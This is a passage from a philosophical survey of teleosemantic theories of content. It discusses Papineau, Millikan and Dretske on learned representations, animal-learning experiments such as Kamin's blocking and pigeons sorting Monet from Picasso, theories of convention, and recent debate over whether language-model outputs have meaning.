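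Fodor had objected, against Dretske's early theory, that a teacher's intentions already have content. Papineau is less exposed to this objection, because encouragement matters in his theory only as a result that the child's learning mechanism favours. Still, the child gets encouragement for blue things and not for others because the adults grasp "blue". Papineau accepted something like this for concepts that people learn along with a public language. The purpose of the concept of arthritis, for instance, may be to enable someone to use the word as the rest of the community does. The theory then needs a separate account of how the community's word got its meaning.

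### Desires first

A belief has no characteristic results, since how people act on it depends on what they want. Papineau therefore began with desires, and held that a desire is for the result that explains why selection or learning preserved it. The purpose of beliefs is to help satisfy desires, and a belief's truth condition is the circumstance that guarantees that actions based on it will do so. Someone who wants ice cream and goes to a shop because they believe it is open will get some if the shop is open and their other relevant beliefs are true.

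The principle that true beliefs lead to satisfied desires does not by itself determine the content of either. Papineau compared it to a single equation with two unknowns. If we reinterpreted all of someone's beliefs as being about different objects, and their desires to match, the principle would still hold. The history of selection rules out such reinterpretations by fixing what the desires are for.

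Papineau also had to deal with useful false beliefs. Natural selection may have disposed people to believe, before an unavoidable fight, that they will not get hurt, because people who believe this don't flinch. The belief then seems to have a purpose that it serves even when it is false. Papineau replied that this is a special purpose, and that content depends on the normal purpose of beliefs, which is to satisfy desires. If a coward wants above all to stay unhurt, and joins the battle because somebody has persuaded him that he will not get hurt, he gets what he wants only if the belief is true.

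Papineau's main argument that learned states are products of selection starts from differences between brains. Two people who want ice cream are probably in physically different brain states, yet both states tend to lead to getting ice cream. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if physically different causes shared an effect by chance. Thermostats of different designs all stop water heaters from overheating, but that is no coincidence, because designers chose them for that purpose. Papineau thought that learning similarly selects desires and beliefs for their effects. The argument makes it likely that something has matched these states to their results. But an evolved mechanism that builds whatever state will do the job, as Millikan supposes, would explain the match just as well, so the argument doesn't favour Papineau's account over hers.

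In *Naturalistic Representation*, a review of the 1987 book, Michael Devitt (1991) doubted that each belief and desire could have its own function. He pointed out that hair may have a function although no single hair has a particular one. He also asked about desires that may never be satisfied, such as the desire to be rich and famous or that anti-realism will perish. If nobody has ever satisfied such a desire, the reward of satisfying it cannot have led learning to preserve it.

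Devitt also objected to Papineau's claim that a type of belief must have a history of usually being true. Birds that hawks hunt take fright at shadows and harmless birds, because a false alarm does them far less harm than a missed hawk. Their alarm states may have been false most of the time throughout their history. Papineau's 1993 theory is less vulnerable to this objection because it ties truth to the condition in which acting on a state brings the desired result, and this condition need not hold most times the state occurs.

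### Where the two routes part

Millikan needs to assume less than Papineau about how learning works. She mentions trial and error, imprinting, imitation and reasoning from premises. Any of these can give its products derived functions if evolution shaped it to turn experience into suitable states. It need not try out alternatives, and a single experience may be enough. For Papineau, a learned state has no function until learning has kept some states and discarded others because of their effects. Devitt objected that a state can surely be a belief with a definite content before its type could have been selected. Papineau could perhaps answer that a small child's first attempts at colours are only raw material for selection, like a new mutation. This answer is harder to accept for an adult who hears once that Lima is the capital of Peru. Papineau would have to say that the adult's belief gets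 its content from concepts that have a history of selection.

Evolution plays some part in learned content on both theories. Papineau described a hierarchy of selection mechanisms. Suppose some animals have learned various ways of getting bananas down from trees. They learned them because they wanted bananas, and they came to want bananas because an innate mechanism favours desires for things that have accompanied pleasure or relief from pain. Genetic selection explains why they have this mechanism. But learning gives their habits the function of getting bananas, and by Papineau's definition it would do so even if the innate mechanism had arisen by accident.

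Papineau accepted that an exact replica of you, formed by coincidence a moment ago, would have no beliefs or desires with content. On his definition, the replica should start to acquire some as it learned from the results of its actions. It could not acquire any through derived functions, because its learning mechanism would have no function from which they could derive.

But Millikan did not think that every function goes back to genes. In *The Language–Thought Partnership*, she lists that idea among the misunderstandings that arose because she used to call proper functions "biological". In a later reply to Godfrey-Smith, which Polo Camacho and Symons quote in *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation*, she names genes, culture and learning as means of selection that can give representations their purposes. So she could accept some of Papineau's direct functions alongside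 her derived ones, though her definition would still require that something be copied.

The theories differ more sharply over faulty learning. An otter pup whose mother eats sea urchins might end up chewing pebbles because its learning mechanism goes wrong. If the process was close enough to normal, Millikan can say that the pup's state has the derived function of making it eat urchins and fails to perform it. On Papineau's theory, the result depends on the fault. If damage has made crunching rewarding in itself, learning has preserved the pup's habit because it produces the crunch, so producing the crunch is the habit's function, and the habit performs it. If the new connections formed at random, regardless of their effects, the state has no function and therefore no content. Papineau and Garson later used addiction as a real case that distinguishes the two accounts of function.

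Millikan's verdict fits the ordinary thought that something is wrong with this pup. But it relies on a requirement that the process resemble the normal one to an "undefined degree". This vagueness is harmless for a mildly confused learner, but for a badly damaged one the theory may not determine what its states represent, or whether they represent anything.

### Are derived functions a makeshift?

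Garson conceded in 2019 that derived functions "get the job done", meaning that they let the traditional theory give functions to the products of learning. But he thought it inelegant to deny direct functions to everything not produced by copying, and then give these things functions of a lesser rank. Capraru objected in 2024 that the theory lacks unity, because a direct function depends on a history of selection and a derived one depends on what some mechanism has just done.

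Roloff replies to both that adapted and derived functions are not additions to the theory. Saying that the chameleon's mechanism has the function of turning the skin blue only means that it has the function of matching the background and that the background is blue. The same history of selection underlies both descriptions. Anyone who accepts that some functions are relational must therefore accept adapted and derived functions too. This includes Garson, whose own theory would allow relational functions. The argument seems right but limited in scope. Roloff does not take it as a reason to reject Garson's theory, since a learned state might have both a derived function and one it owes to selection during learning.

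Millikan's notion of a relational function also helps with a question that Polo Camacho and Symons raise about what makes a content novel. Whether a content counts as new depends on how generally we describe it. A coyote may never have met a particular rabbit, but its ancestors met plenty of rabbits. Similarly, a window pane made in 2017 is a new object with an old function, protection from the rain. Relational functions are descriptions general enough to cover both old and new cases.

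Garson's other criticism is that derived functions explain too narrow a range of contents. A bee can report a new location by changing the angle of its dance, but no change of angle will produce a dance about communism. Roloff replies that this limitation is specific to bees, and that a mechanism with a more flexible rule could produce states about almost anything.

That reply depends heavily on what the rules of human learning are. It is easy to believe that selection favoured otters that eat what their mothers eat. Roloff finds it plausible that people have a mechanism for forming a concept of whatever they have just experienced, but evidence for such a mechanism would have to come from psychology and neuroscience. If evolution instead gave people several narrower mechanisms, each for learning about one kind of thing, such as food, faces or places, a concept of democracy has a derived function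 only if one or more of those mechanisms had the function of producing such a concept.

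## What a history of reward leaves undecided about content, 1981–2018

Dretske, Millikan and Papineau all believed that learning can give a new state a function. If they were right, it is still hard to say which function the state gets, even in a very simple case.

An experimenter puts a hungry pigeon in a box with a key, a small panel on the wall that lights up when the bird can peck it for grain. On each of 100 trials, the key is red and round, and pecking it brings grain. By the end, a state in the bird's brain becomes active whenever the bird sees the key, and makes it peck. This state might mean "red", "round", "red and round" or "source of grain". All four descriptions were true of the key on every trial, so reward cannot have favoured one over the others.

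The four contents disagree about when the bird makes a mistake. Suppose that three new keys each trigger the state:

| Content of the state | Red square key, no grain | Green round key, grain | Red round key, no grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | correct | wrong | correct |
| "Round" | wrong | correct | correct |
| "Red and round" | wrong | wrong | correct |
| "Source of grain" | wrong | correct | wrong |

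The wiring of the apparatus can't explain what the bird learned. If the experimenter connected the grain hopper to a colour sensor, the hopper would have delivered grain for a red square key and not for a green round one, but neither key ever appeared. With a shape sensor instead, the same 100 trials would have had the same effect on the bird.

### Coincidence, distance and benefit

The pigeon's case combines three problems that need different treatment. One arises when properties always occur together, as redness and roundness did for the pigeon. Fodor raised this problem for evolutionary theories in 1990. If all the small, dark, moving things around a frog are flies, and all the flies are small, dark and moving, then a disposition to snap at flies is exactly as useful as a disposition to snap at small, dark, moving things. A few trials with red square keys would be enough to separate colour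 from shape for the pigeon.

The distality problem also reappears, since light from the key and an image on the bird's retina came before the grain on every trial too. Adding trials with different keys doesn't help much, because light from each key also reaches the retina before the grain arrives.

The last problem is whether the state is about the object or the benefit, the red key or the grain. This problem remains even if the two don't always occur together. If the hopper had jammed on ten of the 100 trials, the red key would have brought no grain on those trials, but the bird would still have learned to peck. A full explanation of the learning would still mention both, since the red key set off the pecks and the grain made them more frequent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an evolutionary parallel from Neander. A change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes lets them take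 up more oxygen, so they can live on higher ground, find richer pasture there and survive better. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects, and the history alone does not single out one of them as its function.

### Dretske's bacteria

Dretske tackled the problem in 1986 with the example of ocean bacteria that live only where there is no oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down into the oxygen-free sediment. If somebody holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die.

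Dretske saw that whether this is a natural case of misrepresentation depends on how we describe the magnets' function. They have failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria had no other way of finding the sediment, so selection could not favour indicating oxygen-free conditions without also favouring indicating the field's direction. A second sense, such as sensitivity to light, would only lengthen the rival content to "magnetic north or dim light".

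Dretske's solution was to require learning. Suppose the pigeon learns that a click also signals grain, and later that a buzz does, and that each cue comes to activate the same internal state. Any list of the cues goes out of date when the bird learns another, so Dretske concluded that the state does not have the function of indicating any fixed list of them. The grain stays the same as the cues change, so the state represents grain.

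The obvious reply is that the list can change. The state could mean "red key or click" on Monday and "red key, click or buzz" on Tuesday. Or it could have an open-ended content that never needs updating, such as "one of whatever cues currently go with grain". In 1987 Barry Loewer discussed whether the ability to learn new cues solves the distality problem. The question has been controversial since then, and Garson and Peter Schulte have recently debated it again.

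Dretske has a fairly good answer to the problem of the changing list of cues. Each cue joined the list because grain followed it, so grain explains the list's membership, and no cue does. But the grain affected the bird's brain only through its taste and its feel in the beak. If somebody had filled the hopper with plastic beads that tasted and felt like grain, the bird would have learned the same cues. Every cue was also followed by those sensations, which explain the list's membership as well as the grain does. So the proposal may rule out visual cues as the content but still make the content the taste and feel of grain, rather than grain itself.

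The learning requirement also has the awkward consequence that innate perceptual systems can't misrepresent anything, because only animals that can learn new cues would have states with definite contents. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped the requirement, except for content that explains behaviour.

### Which feature gained control?

The simplest way to find out which features of a situation an animal has learned about is to present the features separately. The psychologist Leon Kamin reported doing this with rats in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967). The rats had learned to press a bar for food. While they were pressing, a signal came on for three minutes and ended in a brief electric shock. A rat that has learned to expect the shock presses less during the signal. Kamin divided the number of presses during the signal by the total for the signal and the three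 minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means that the signal had no effect, and a ratio near zero means that the rat almost stopped pressing.

Kamin gave one group of rats eight trials on which a light and a noise came on together and were followed by a shock. When he then tested them with the light alone, their median ratio was .05 (a lower ratio means a stronger response), so they had learned that the light meant shock. A second group had the same eight trials, but after 16 trials on which the noise alone came before the shock, and their ratio for the light was .45. Rats that had only ever had shocks after the noise scored .44, so the second group had apparently learned nothing about the light. Kamin called this *blocking*. The order of training mattered, because rats that had the noise-only trials after the combined ones scored .25. Kamin attributed their weaker response, compared with the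 first group's, to the days that had passed before the test.

In a companion report, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin gave rats 24 combined trials instead of eight, and the ratio was still .45. With only four noise trials beforehand, the block was partial, with a ratio of .26. The rats had noticed the light, since 106 of the 153 that had learned about the noise pressed more on the first trial when the light was added. Kamin suggested that they learned nothing about the light because the noise already predicted the shock, making the light redundant.

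A shock had followed the light every time for the blocked rats. A cue can therefore fail to gain control of behaviour even when the outcome has always followed it, and Dretske's theory needs to allow for this. Kamin's rats were learning to fear a signal, but he reports that H. M. Jenkins got very similar results in the same laboratory with pigeons working for food. So a pigeon that first learned to peck at red keys of many shapes, and was then trained on red round ones, would probably learn little about roundness.

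The pigeon with the 100 trials had no such preliminary training. In Kamin's experiments, every rat trained from the start on light and noise together responded to each of them separately. If pigeons are similar, this bird will peck to some extent at both a red square key and a green round one. That behavior doesn't fit the contents "red", "round" or "red and round" very well.

A different kind of experiment bears on whether an animal has learned about the benefit as well as the cue. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981), hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and got another kind free. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson,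 2005) describes the method, which was to make the rats ill with an injection of lithium chloride after they had eaten. When the rats next had access to the lever, pressing it produced nothing. In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

Because the lever was empty during the test, no rat could find out that pressing now led to something nasty. The rats must have drawn on what they had already learned about which food the lever produced, so reward had done more than strengthen a connection between the lever and a movement. If the pigeon pecked less after the grain had made it ill, we would have similar evidence that the pigeon represents grain. But we wouldn't know whether the state triggered by the key is what represents it. That state might mean only "red", while another state records that pecking at red things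 brings grain.

Continued pressing would be harder to interpret. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for a sugar solution. Half the rats had the injection straight afterwards, and half had it six hours later, too late to affect how they valued the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness also performed the first action less. The researchers proposed that control of the earlier action depends on the animal's experience of how good or bad the sugar now is. A rat might therefore keep working for something it represents well because it has not yet discovered its dislike for it.

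### Monet, Picasso and the limits of testing

Experimenters can also vary the training so that no simple feature always goes with reward. Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita (1995), in *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso*, rewarded pigeons for responding to paintings by one artist and not the other. The birds could then tell apart Monet and Picasso paintings they had never seen.

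Vokey and Tangen report in *Learning an Artist's Style* that each bird trained on ten paintings by each artist until it was 90 per cent correct on two successive trials, which took between six and 22 trials. The birds didn't need colour or the sharper edges that Picassos tend to have, because they still sorted the paintings when the experimenters removed the colour or blurred the pictures. They also tended to treat Braque like Picasso and Cézanne like Monet. The birds did worse when the paintings were upside down, and according to Gizmodo, a technology news site, they failed with inverted Monets but not with inverted Picassos.

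Vokey and Tangen found a simpler explanation for these pigeons' behaviour than that they had learned to represent cubism, or at least the style of Picasso. They fed the same paintings, as grids of coloured dots, to a program that finds broad patterns of variation across a set of images and then draws the best straight dividing line between the two artists. Their 20 simulated pigeons reproduced the results of all the tests, mostly by using the first eight or so patterns. The tests had shown that neither colour nor sharpness was essential, but they did not rule out these patterns, which accompanied Picasso's style throughout the training. We also can't assume that pigeons always rely on the same features. In a later study of "good" and "bad" pictures, described in Scientific American's *The Pigeon as Art Critic*, Watanabe's birds did poorly when the colour was removed.

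More tests could narrow the options further. But such a test shows which pictures a bird pecks at now, whereas on a selected-effects theory, content depends on the past. If the state represented whatever triggers it in a test, the disjunction problem would return.

Present dispositions are still evidence about the past. A bird that pecks equally at red keys of every shape was probably responding to colour during training as well. But a test can alter the disposition it measures, so Kamin reported only the first test trial for each rat, since every trial without a shock taught the rat something new. With that precaution, tests of this kind can show whether redness or roundness caused the pecks that brought reward. They can't show whether a peck at a red key is a mistake when the hopper is empty, because people who knew every peck the bird has made or would make could still disagree about that.

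Buckner argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that all theories that look to an animal's past have persistent trouble giving a state a definite content while leaving room for it to be wrong. If the pigeon's state means "red", we can point to the feature that produced the pecks, but the bird isn't wrong when the hopper is empty. If the state means "source of grain", the bird is wrong, but we need a reason to choose the grain over the cue as the content.

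### The user, the maker or the explanation

Millikan chooses the grain because, in her view, content depends on the consumer, the mechanism that uses the state. Garson and Papineau apply this approach to learning in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*. Their example is a rat that learns to eat red things in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. Its eating succeeds when the thing in front of it is edible, so the state that leads it to eat means "edible". By the same reasoning, the pigeon's state means "source of grain". This also explains why the state represents something at a distance rather than the light from the key or the image on the retina, neither of which feeds the pigeon.

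But success depends on much more than grain. The grain must not be poisonous and there must be no hawk nearby, yet it would be absurd to say that the pigeon represents "unpoisoned grain with no hawk about". Millikan replied to a similar objection about frogs that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing states with such specific content only if it could pick up signals carrying that information, which it can't. This reply is sensible, but it means that the consumer no longer determines the content by itself.

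A history of reward also leaves open which effect counts as success. Papineau noted that a desire for food leads to eating, then to the uptake of nutrients, and eventually to survival. In 1998 he proposed that the desire is for the most immediate effect that is specific to it, which here would be getting food. For a learned state, one could argue for an even more immediate effect, the pleasant taste, because learning strengthens whatever leads to that taste, even when the food has no nutritional value.

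Neander instead explained content by the system that produces the state. On this view, a perceptual state represents what that system has the function of responding to. A rat's eyes, like a frog's, can't detect food value, so Garson and Papineau say that on Neander's approach the rat's state means "red". The approach also explains why the state represents the distant red thing rather than the light reaching the eye. The visual system responds to light as a means of responding to red things, not the other way round. This approach makes the best use of the experiments, because they can show which feature the system responds to. But it implies that a pigeon pecking at a red key with an empty hopper has not misrepresented anything.

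Garson and Papineau don't choose between these views, but they point out that both sides agree about what selection or learning has done. The sides disagree about which part of that history matters for content. Perhaps the two views can apply to different states. In *Pigeon nidopallium caudolaterale, entopallium, and mesopallium ventrolaterale neural responses during categorisation* (2020), Anderson, Parra and colleagues recorded from three areas of pigeons' brains while the birds sorted Monets from Picassos. Activity reflected categories based on reward in an area comparable to the prefrontal cortex of mammals, and followed the stimuli in an intermediate visual area. Neander's account seems natural for the visual area, and Millikan's for states closer to the decision to peck.

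Others choose the content that best explains why the behaviour succeeds. Manolo Martínez proposed in 2013 that the frog represents a natural kind, roughly "fly", because the existence of that kind explains why small, dark, moving things so often turn out to be food. This works less well for the pigeon, since redness and grain went together only because the experimenter planned it. Shea's 2018 theory bases content on the relation between inner states and the world that explains how the animal reliably produces a useful outcome. For the pigeon, this probably favours grain, because the key's redness was useful only when it went with grain. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Shea's account is similar enough to Millikan's and Papineau's that it may also yield contents that are too specific.

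### Living with some indeterminacy

Daniel Dennett argued in 1995 that indeterminacy in such cases is not a problem. Papineau also accepted it in 1998 for animals without beliefs and desires, though he later changed his mind. Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's indeterminacy is mild, more like vagueness than a lack of meaning, and that there are good reasons to think it does not extend to human beliefs.

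The pigeon example partly supports this. If a green square key that gives no grain triggered the state, the state would be wrong on all four readings in the table. A state can therefore misrepresent even if it has no single definite content. But the readings differ on whether the state is wrong when the key is red and round and the hopper is empty, which is by far the most common sort of error a pigeon could make. For anyone who wants a theory of content in order to explain errors, this indeterminacy is a more serious problem than the choice between "red" and "red and round".

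Individual learning has a disadvantage compared with evolution, because one hundred trials in a box leave many more accidental coincidences than thousands of generations in a varied environment. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) identify circumstances in which natural selection, too, will produce a belief with the content "X" rather than "X or Y". But nobody can observe the frog's ancestors or change the flies they encountered. Kamin ran more than 1,000 rats in over 100 groups, and could change one part of their history at a time. Engineers can vary the training of machines in much the same way, and the rewards used in that training are often ambiguous as well.

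This advantage is greatest for properties that coincided by chance. An experimenter who wants a pigeon to respond to red alone can reward pecks at red keys of every shape and withhold grain for round keys of other colours. That gives a new bird a clearer history, but it doesn't change what the first bird's state meant after its 100 trials. Experiments can do much less to separate the key from the grain as what the state represents, because a pigeon would have no reason to peck at a key that had no connection to grain.

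## Convention and cultural transmission as sources of meaning, 1969–2025

Unlike a pigeon trained in a box, a child who learns the word "wasp" takes over a sign that other people have used for centuries. The word seems to mean the same thing however the child learned it. Philosophers usually say that words get their meanings by convention, though they disagree about whether a convention depends on the thoughts of the people who follow it.

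### Lewis on coordination

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of convention in a 1969 book. Suppose two friends want to have dinner together and could go to either Luigi's or Fabio's. Neither minds which restaurant it is, as long as the other goes there too. Lewis called this kind of situation a *coordination problem*, and he thought of a convention as an arbitrary solution to a coordination problem that keeps coming up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition clause by clause. Applied to traffic, it makes driving on the right a convention in a country if and only if:

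1. Everyone there drives on the right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to do so.
3. People have roughly the same preferences about who drives where.
4. Each person wants everyone to drive on the right, provided that at least all but one of them do.
5. There is an alternative, driving on the left, which nobody can combine with driving on the right, and each person would want everyone to drive on the left if at least all but one did.

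These facts must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis eventually allowed for occasional exceptions. The convention persists because anyone who expects others to drive on the right has a good reason to do the same.

Signals can solve coordination problems too. In Lewis's example, a sexton sees whether the British soldiers are staying put, coming by land or coming by sea, and hangs no lantern, one lantern or two in the belfry so that Paul Revere knows what to do. Two lanterns don't resemble the sea, and any other code would have worked if both men had used it. This removes the old puzzle of how people could have founded the first language when they would already have needed a language to agree on what its words should mean. On Lewis's account, they only needed to form expectations about each other.

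In ordinary conversation, unlike in Revere's case, there is often no particular action the hearer ought to take, and the hearer just comes to believe something. Lewis therefore changed his definition in 1975 to cover beliefs as well as actions. On this later view, a population uses a language if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language, meaning that speakers try to say only what is true in it and hearers believe them.

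Critics have attacked almost every clause of Lewis's definition. People often lie, and if you want to deceive someone, their trust gives you a reason to say something false. Tyler Burge described an isolated people who believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their words are as arbitrary as anyone else's, but they don't know that there is an alternative, which the definition requires them to know. Even so, *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls Lewis's framework the received view and argues for extending it to conventions that a single individual can have.

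The main limitation of Lewis's account, for a theory of content, is that he explained the meanings of words by people's beliefs, expectations and preferences, which already have content. On his account, convention passes content from thoughts to words but can't be the original source of content.

Later work suggests that signalling may not need so much thought. Brian Skyrms (1996) used a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies that do better than average become more common. In certain signalling games, the population nearly always settles on a stable code, and chance differences at the start determine which one. In 2018, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues found that people playing several such games in small groups behaved much as the model predicts. These results make mutual knowledge look less essential, though they do not show that speakers of real languages manage without expectations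 about each other.

### Millikan on copying

Millikan's account of convention leaves out mutual knowledge. *Language Conventions Made Simple* defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce, and that spreads partly because of precedent rather than because it works better than the alternatives. Eating with chopsticks is a convention, since forks would work as well if everybody had them. People learn from their parents to loosen a stuck jar lid in hot water, but they do it because it works, so it isn't a convention.

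People can follow such a convention without knowing it. Millikan (2021), in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, gives the example of how far apart people stand when they talk. The distance differs between cultures, and people learn it as a skill, because their partner will keep shifting about if the distance is wrong.

In language, people copy a pattern with two halves, a speaker's words and a hearer's response to them. Speakers would stop telling people things if nobody ever believed them, and hearers would stop believing if what they heard were never true. Millikan calls the effect that encourages speakers to keep using a word or construction, and hearers to keep responding to it in the same way, its *stabilizing function*. For example, the stabilizing function of the indicative mood is, roughly, to produce true beliefs in hearers.

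Someone shouts "Wasp!", the others look round and move away, and nobody gets stung. Speakers and their friends both want the friends to avoid stings, so the warning and the response both survive. The response is useful, in the normal way, only when there is a wasp nearby, so the presence of a wasp is what makes the warning true.

Now suppose Nina's parents, who know little about insects, taught her the word by pointing at hoverflies, which are striped like wasps but harmless. One day she sees a hoverfly on a friend's sleeve and shouts "Wasp!" She is using the word as she learned it. On a theory like Dretske's, the state in her head may well be about hoverflies, or striped insects in general, because she learned the word from them. But her warning is false. Her friend jumps back for nothing, and warnings like this are not why people have kept using the word.

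Millikan would say that Nina's shout has two functions, which here conflict. It derives one from Nina's purpose of drawing attention to this kind of insect, and has the other because it is an instance of an English word. Neither Nina's intention nor her unusual lessons can change what the word means.

Such mistakes can also be common. A child will keep pestering a parent for sweets even if it seldom works, and most of the things that make us blink would never have hit the eye. Similarly, a word needs to have its usual effect only often enough to be worth using. If everyone in Nina's village started to use "wasp" for hoverflies, and hearers responded by looking for hoverflies, that response would eventually be what kept the word in use there, and its meaning would have changed.

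The warning "Wasp!" raises the same problem as the pigeon's key, because its history seems to fit "stinging insect" as well as it fits "wasp". However, people also use "wasp" in sentences about nests, jam and figs, and they have a separate word for bees. A word in a large vocabulary has a more varied history than a pigeon's state after 100 trials, so its history probably fits fewer contents.

### What speakers copy and what survives

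If cultural transmission is a form of selection, it needs something that people copy, variation, and a reason some variants last longer than others. People copy forms together with the usual responses to them. Variation comes from slips, accents, coinages, jokes and misunderstandings. Which variants survive depends on more than stabilizing functions. According to *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, a linguistic variant may have an advantage because it is easy to learn, easy to produce, or useful for communication. Only the last of these has much to do with what the words are about.

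Millikan says speakers and hearers adjust to each other in a process parallel to biological evolution, "but with learning standing in for natural selection". Each person learns from their own successes and failures, but they learn to fit in with habits that others already have. So individual learning plays a large part in giving a word its meaning, though no single person's learning determines it.

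### Languages that nobody designed

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, separated ease of learning from usefulness. They asked people, in chains of ten, to learn an "alien" language for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle, in black, blue or red, moving horizontally, bouncing or spiralling. The first language in each chain gave every picture a random label. The computer taught the first person 14 of these labels and then tested them on all 27 pictures. Their answers, including guesses for pictures they had never seen, became the language for the next person, who again saw only about half of it. Nobody knew that their answers would go to anyone else, and many didn't notice that the test included new pictures.

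The researchers scored error from 0 (identical) to 1, based on how many letters they had to change to turn each person's labels into the previous person's. In four chains, error fell by an average of 0.75 between the first generation and the last. Towards the end of some chains, people reproduced the whole language perfectly, although they had not seen the labels for half of the pictures.

They could do this because the languages had become structured. In one chain, by the eighth person, everything that moved horizontally was *tuge*, everything that spiralled was *poi*, and bouncing things had different names according to their shape. Anyone who had learned these rules could label a new picture correctly. To measure structure, Kirby and colleagues calculated how closely similarity between labels matched similarity between pictures, and compared the result with 1,000 random shuffles of the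 same labels. The score, in standard deviations above chance, rose by an average of 5.6.

But the languages had also become much less informative. Each of the four chains began with 27 different words, and they ended with two, four, five and four. Most of the 27 pictures then shared a word with other pictures, so the word alone could not identify which one was meant.

A second experiment, also with four chains, changed only the training set. If a label applied to several pictures, the computer kept only one of those pictures in the next person's training set, so a word that covered everything could no longer spread. This time the chains ended with between 12 and 23 words, the error still fell by an average of 0.43, and the structure score rose by 6.8. In the best example, each label had one part for the colour, one for the shape and one for the movement, with a single exception. The participants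 did the same task as before and did not know that the computer was removing ambiguous labels.

These experiments show that transmission can make a language learnable and systematic without anyone intending it, but not that it makes a language good for saying true things. A label in the experiment was right if it matched the previous person's label. Nobody had to rely on it to find or avoid anything, so nothing favoured labels that were more informative about the pictures. Kirby and colleagues themselves say that the languages need not become better for communication. Even in the second experiment, the computer supplied the pressure against ambiguity, standing in for the needs of real speakers and hearers. Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, passed along sequences that had no meanings. People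 only had to recall them, and language-like patterns still emerged.

This matters for Millikan's theory because we can explain why a form survives without saying what it means. If *tuge* spread because it was easy to remember, that explains its survival but not its meaning. A stabilizing function requires a hearer's response that benefits both speaker and hearer, and the experiments included no such response.

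There is also reason to doubt that the process was purely selection. Learners kept some labels and lost others, but they also guessed at rules and invented labels to fit them, so the variation was far from random. Part of the process does resemble selection. According to *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, changes to a language persist to the extent that later learners can learn them. In the first experiment, a label that covered many pictures was also more likely to appear in the next training set.

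### Culturally selected ways of thinking

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that culture shapes how people think as well as the words they use. She takes reading as her model. Writing is too recent for people to have evolved genes for reading it, yet children learn from other people to read, and this specialised skill changes how their brains work. Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds develop in much the same way. In her view, genes provide powerful general learning abilities and a tendency to attend to other people, children develop the rest through social interaction, and the versions that work well spread.

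Deaf people in Nicaragua created a new sign language in recent decades. Adults who had learned an early form of it, with few signs for mental states, were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. They improved as they learned more of those signs.

Critics reply that infants seem to understand false beliefs before anyone could have taught them to. In a 2005 experiment, Onishi and Baillargeon found that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched for a toy in a place where that person should not have expected it. Later attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results, which weakens this objection. A stronger objection is that Heyes needs evidence of selection as well as of learning. To show that culture selected a way of understanding minds, one would need to find rival ways that people pass on and see which spreads. There is much less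 evidence of such selection than of children learning from adults.

If Heyes is right, though, a concept might get its function from a way of forming concepts that survived because one generation taught it to the next.

### Text from a language model

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that sentences written by language models are meaningful, and that we can decide this without first deciding whether anything inside the model represents the world. Grindrod doubts that learning to predict text gives a model's internal states content about the world, but thinks it is a mistake to conclude from this that the output is meaningless.

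One of the two theories of language Grindrod relies on is Gareth Evans's theory of names. On this theory, some people, the *consumers*, can use "Aristotle" only because others, the *producers*, dealt directly with Aristotle and passed on information under that name. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name, yet we can all talk about Aristotle. A language model could likewise be a consumer, but of every name it uses.

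On Millikan's theory, a word in a language model's output has its usual meaning if it belongs to the same line of copies as our own words. An ant's trail that happens to form the shape of a sentence has no meaning, because the ant copied nothing. A language model produces "wasp" because of how people have used "wasp", and they used it that way partly because of its stabilizing function. Grindrod thinks this would not be true of a crude program that chooses each word based only on the one before it, because the program would not capture the reasons people used the word. This distinction seems doubtful. The crude program's words also pass Millikan's test for copying, since they would have been different if people had written differently. So either the crude program also produces meaningful words, or copying alone is not enough to give words meaning.

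Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. Suppose Sita mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see the baseball bat and would naturally interpret her words in a way that makes them true. Yet most people would judge that she has said something false, so her intention must determine which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to connect the speaker to one of them. The intention need not be conscious, as long as Sita's thought about the animal explains why she spoke.

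Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has no such thoughts, since all its training is in predicting pieces of text. They hold that when a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "a bat is a mammal", there is no fact about what "bat" means. Readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence. They call this *ersatz meaning* and think it explains how people can learn from meaningless text.

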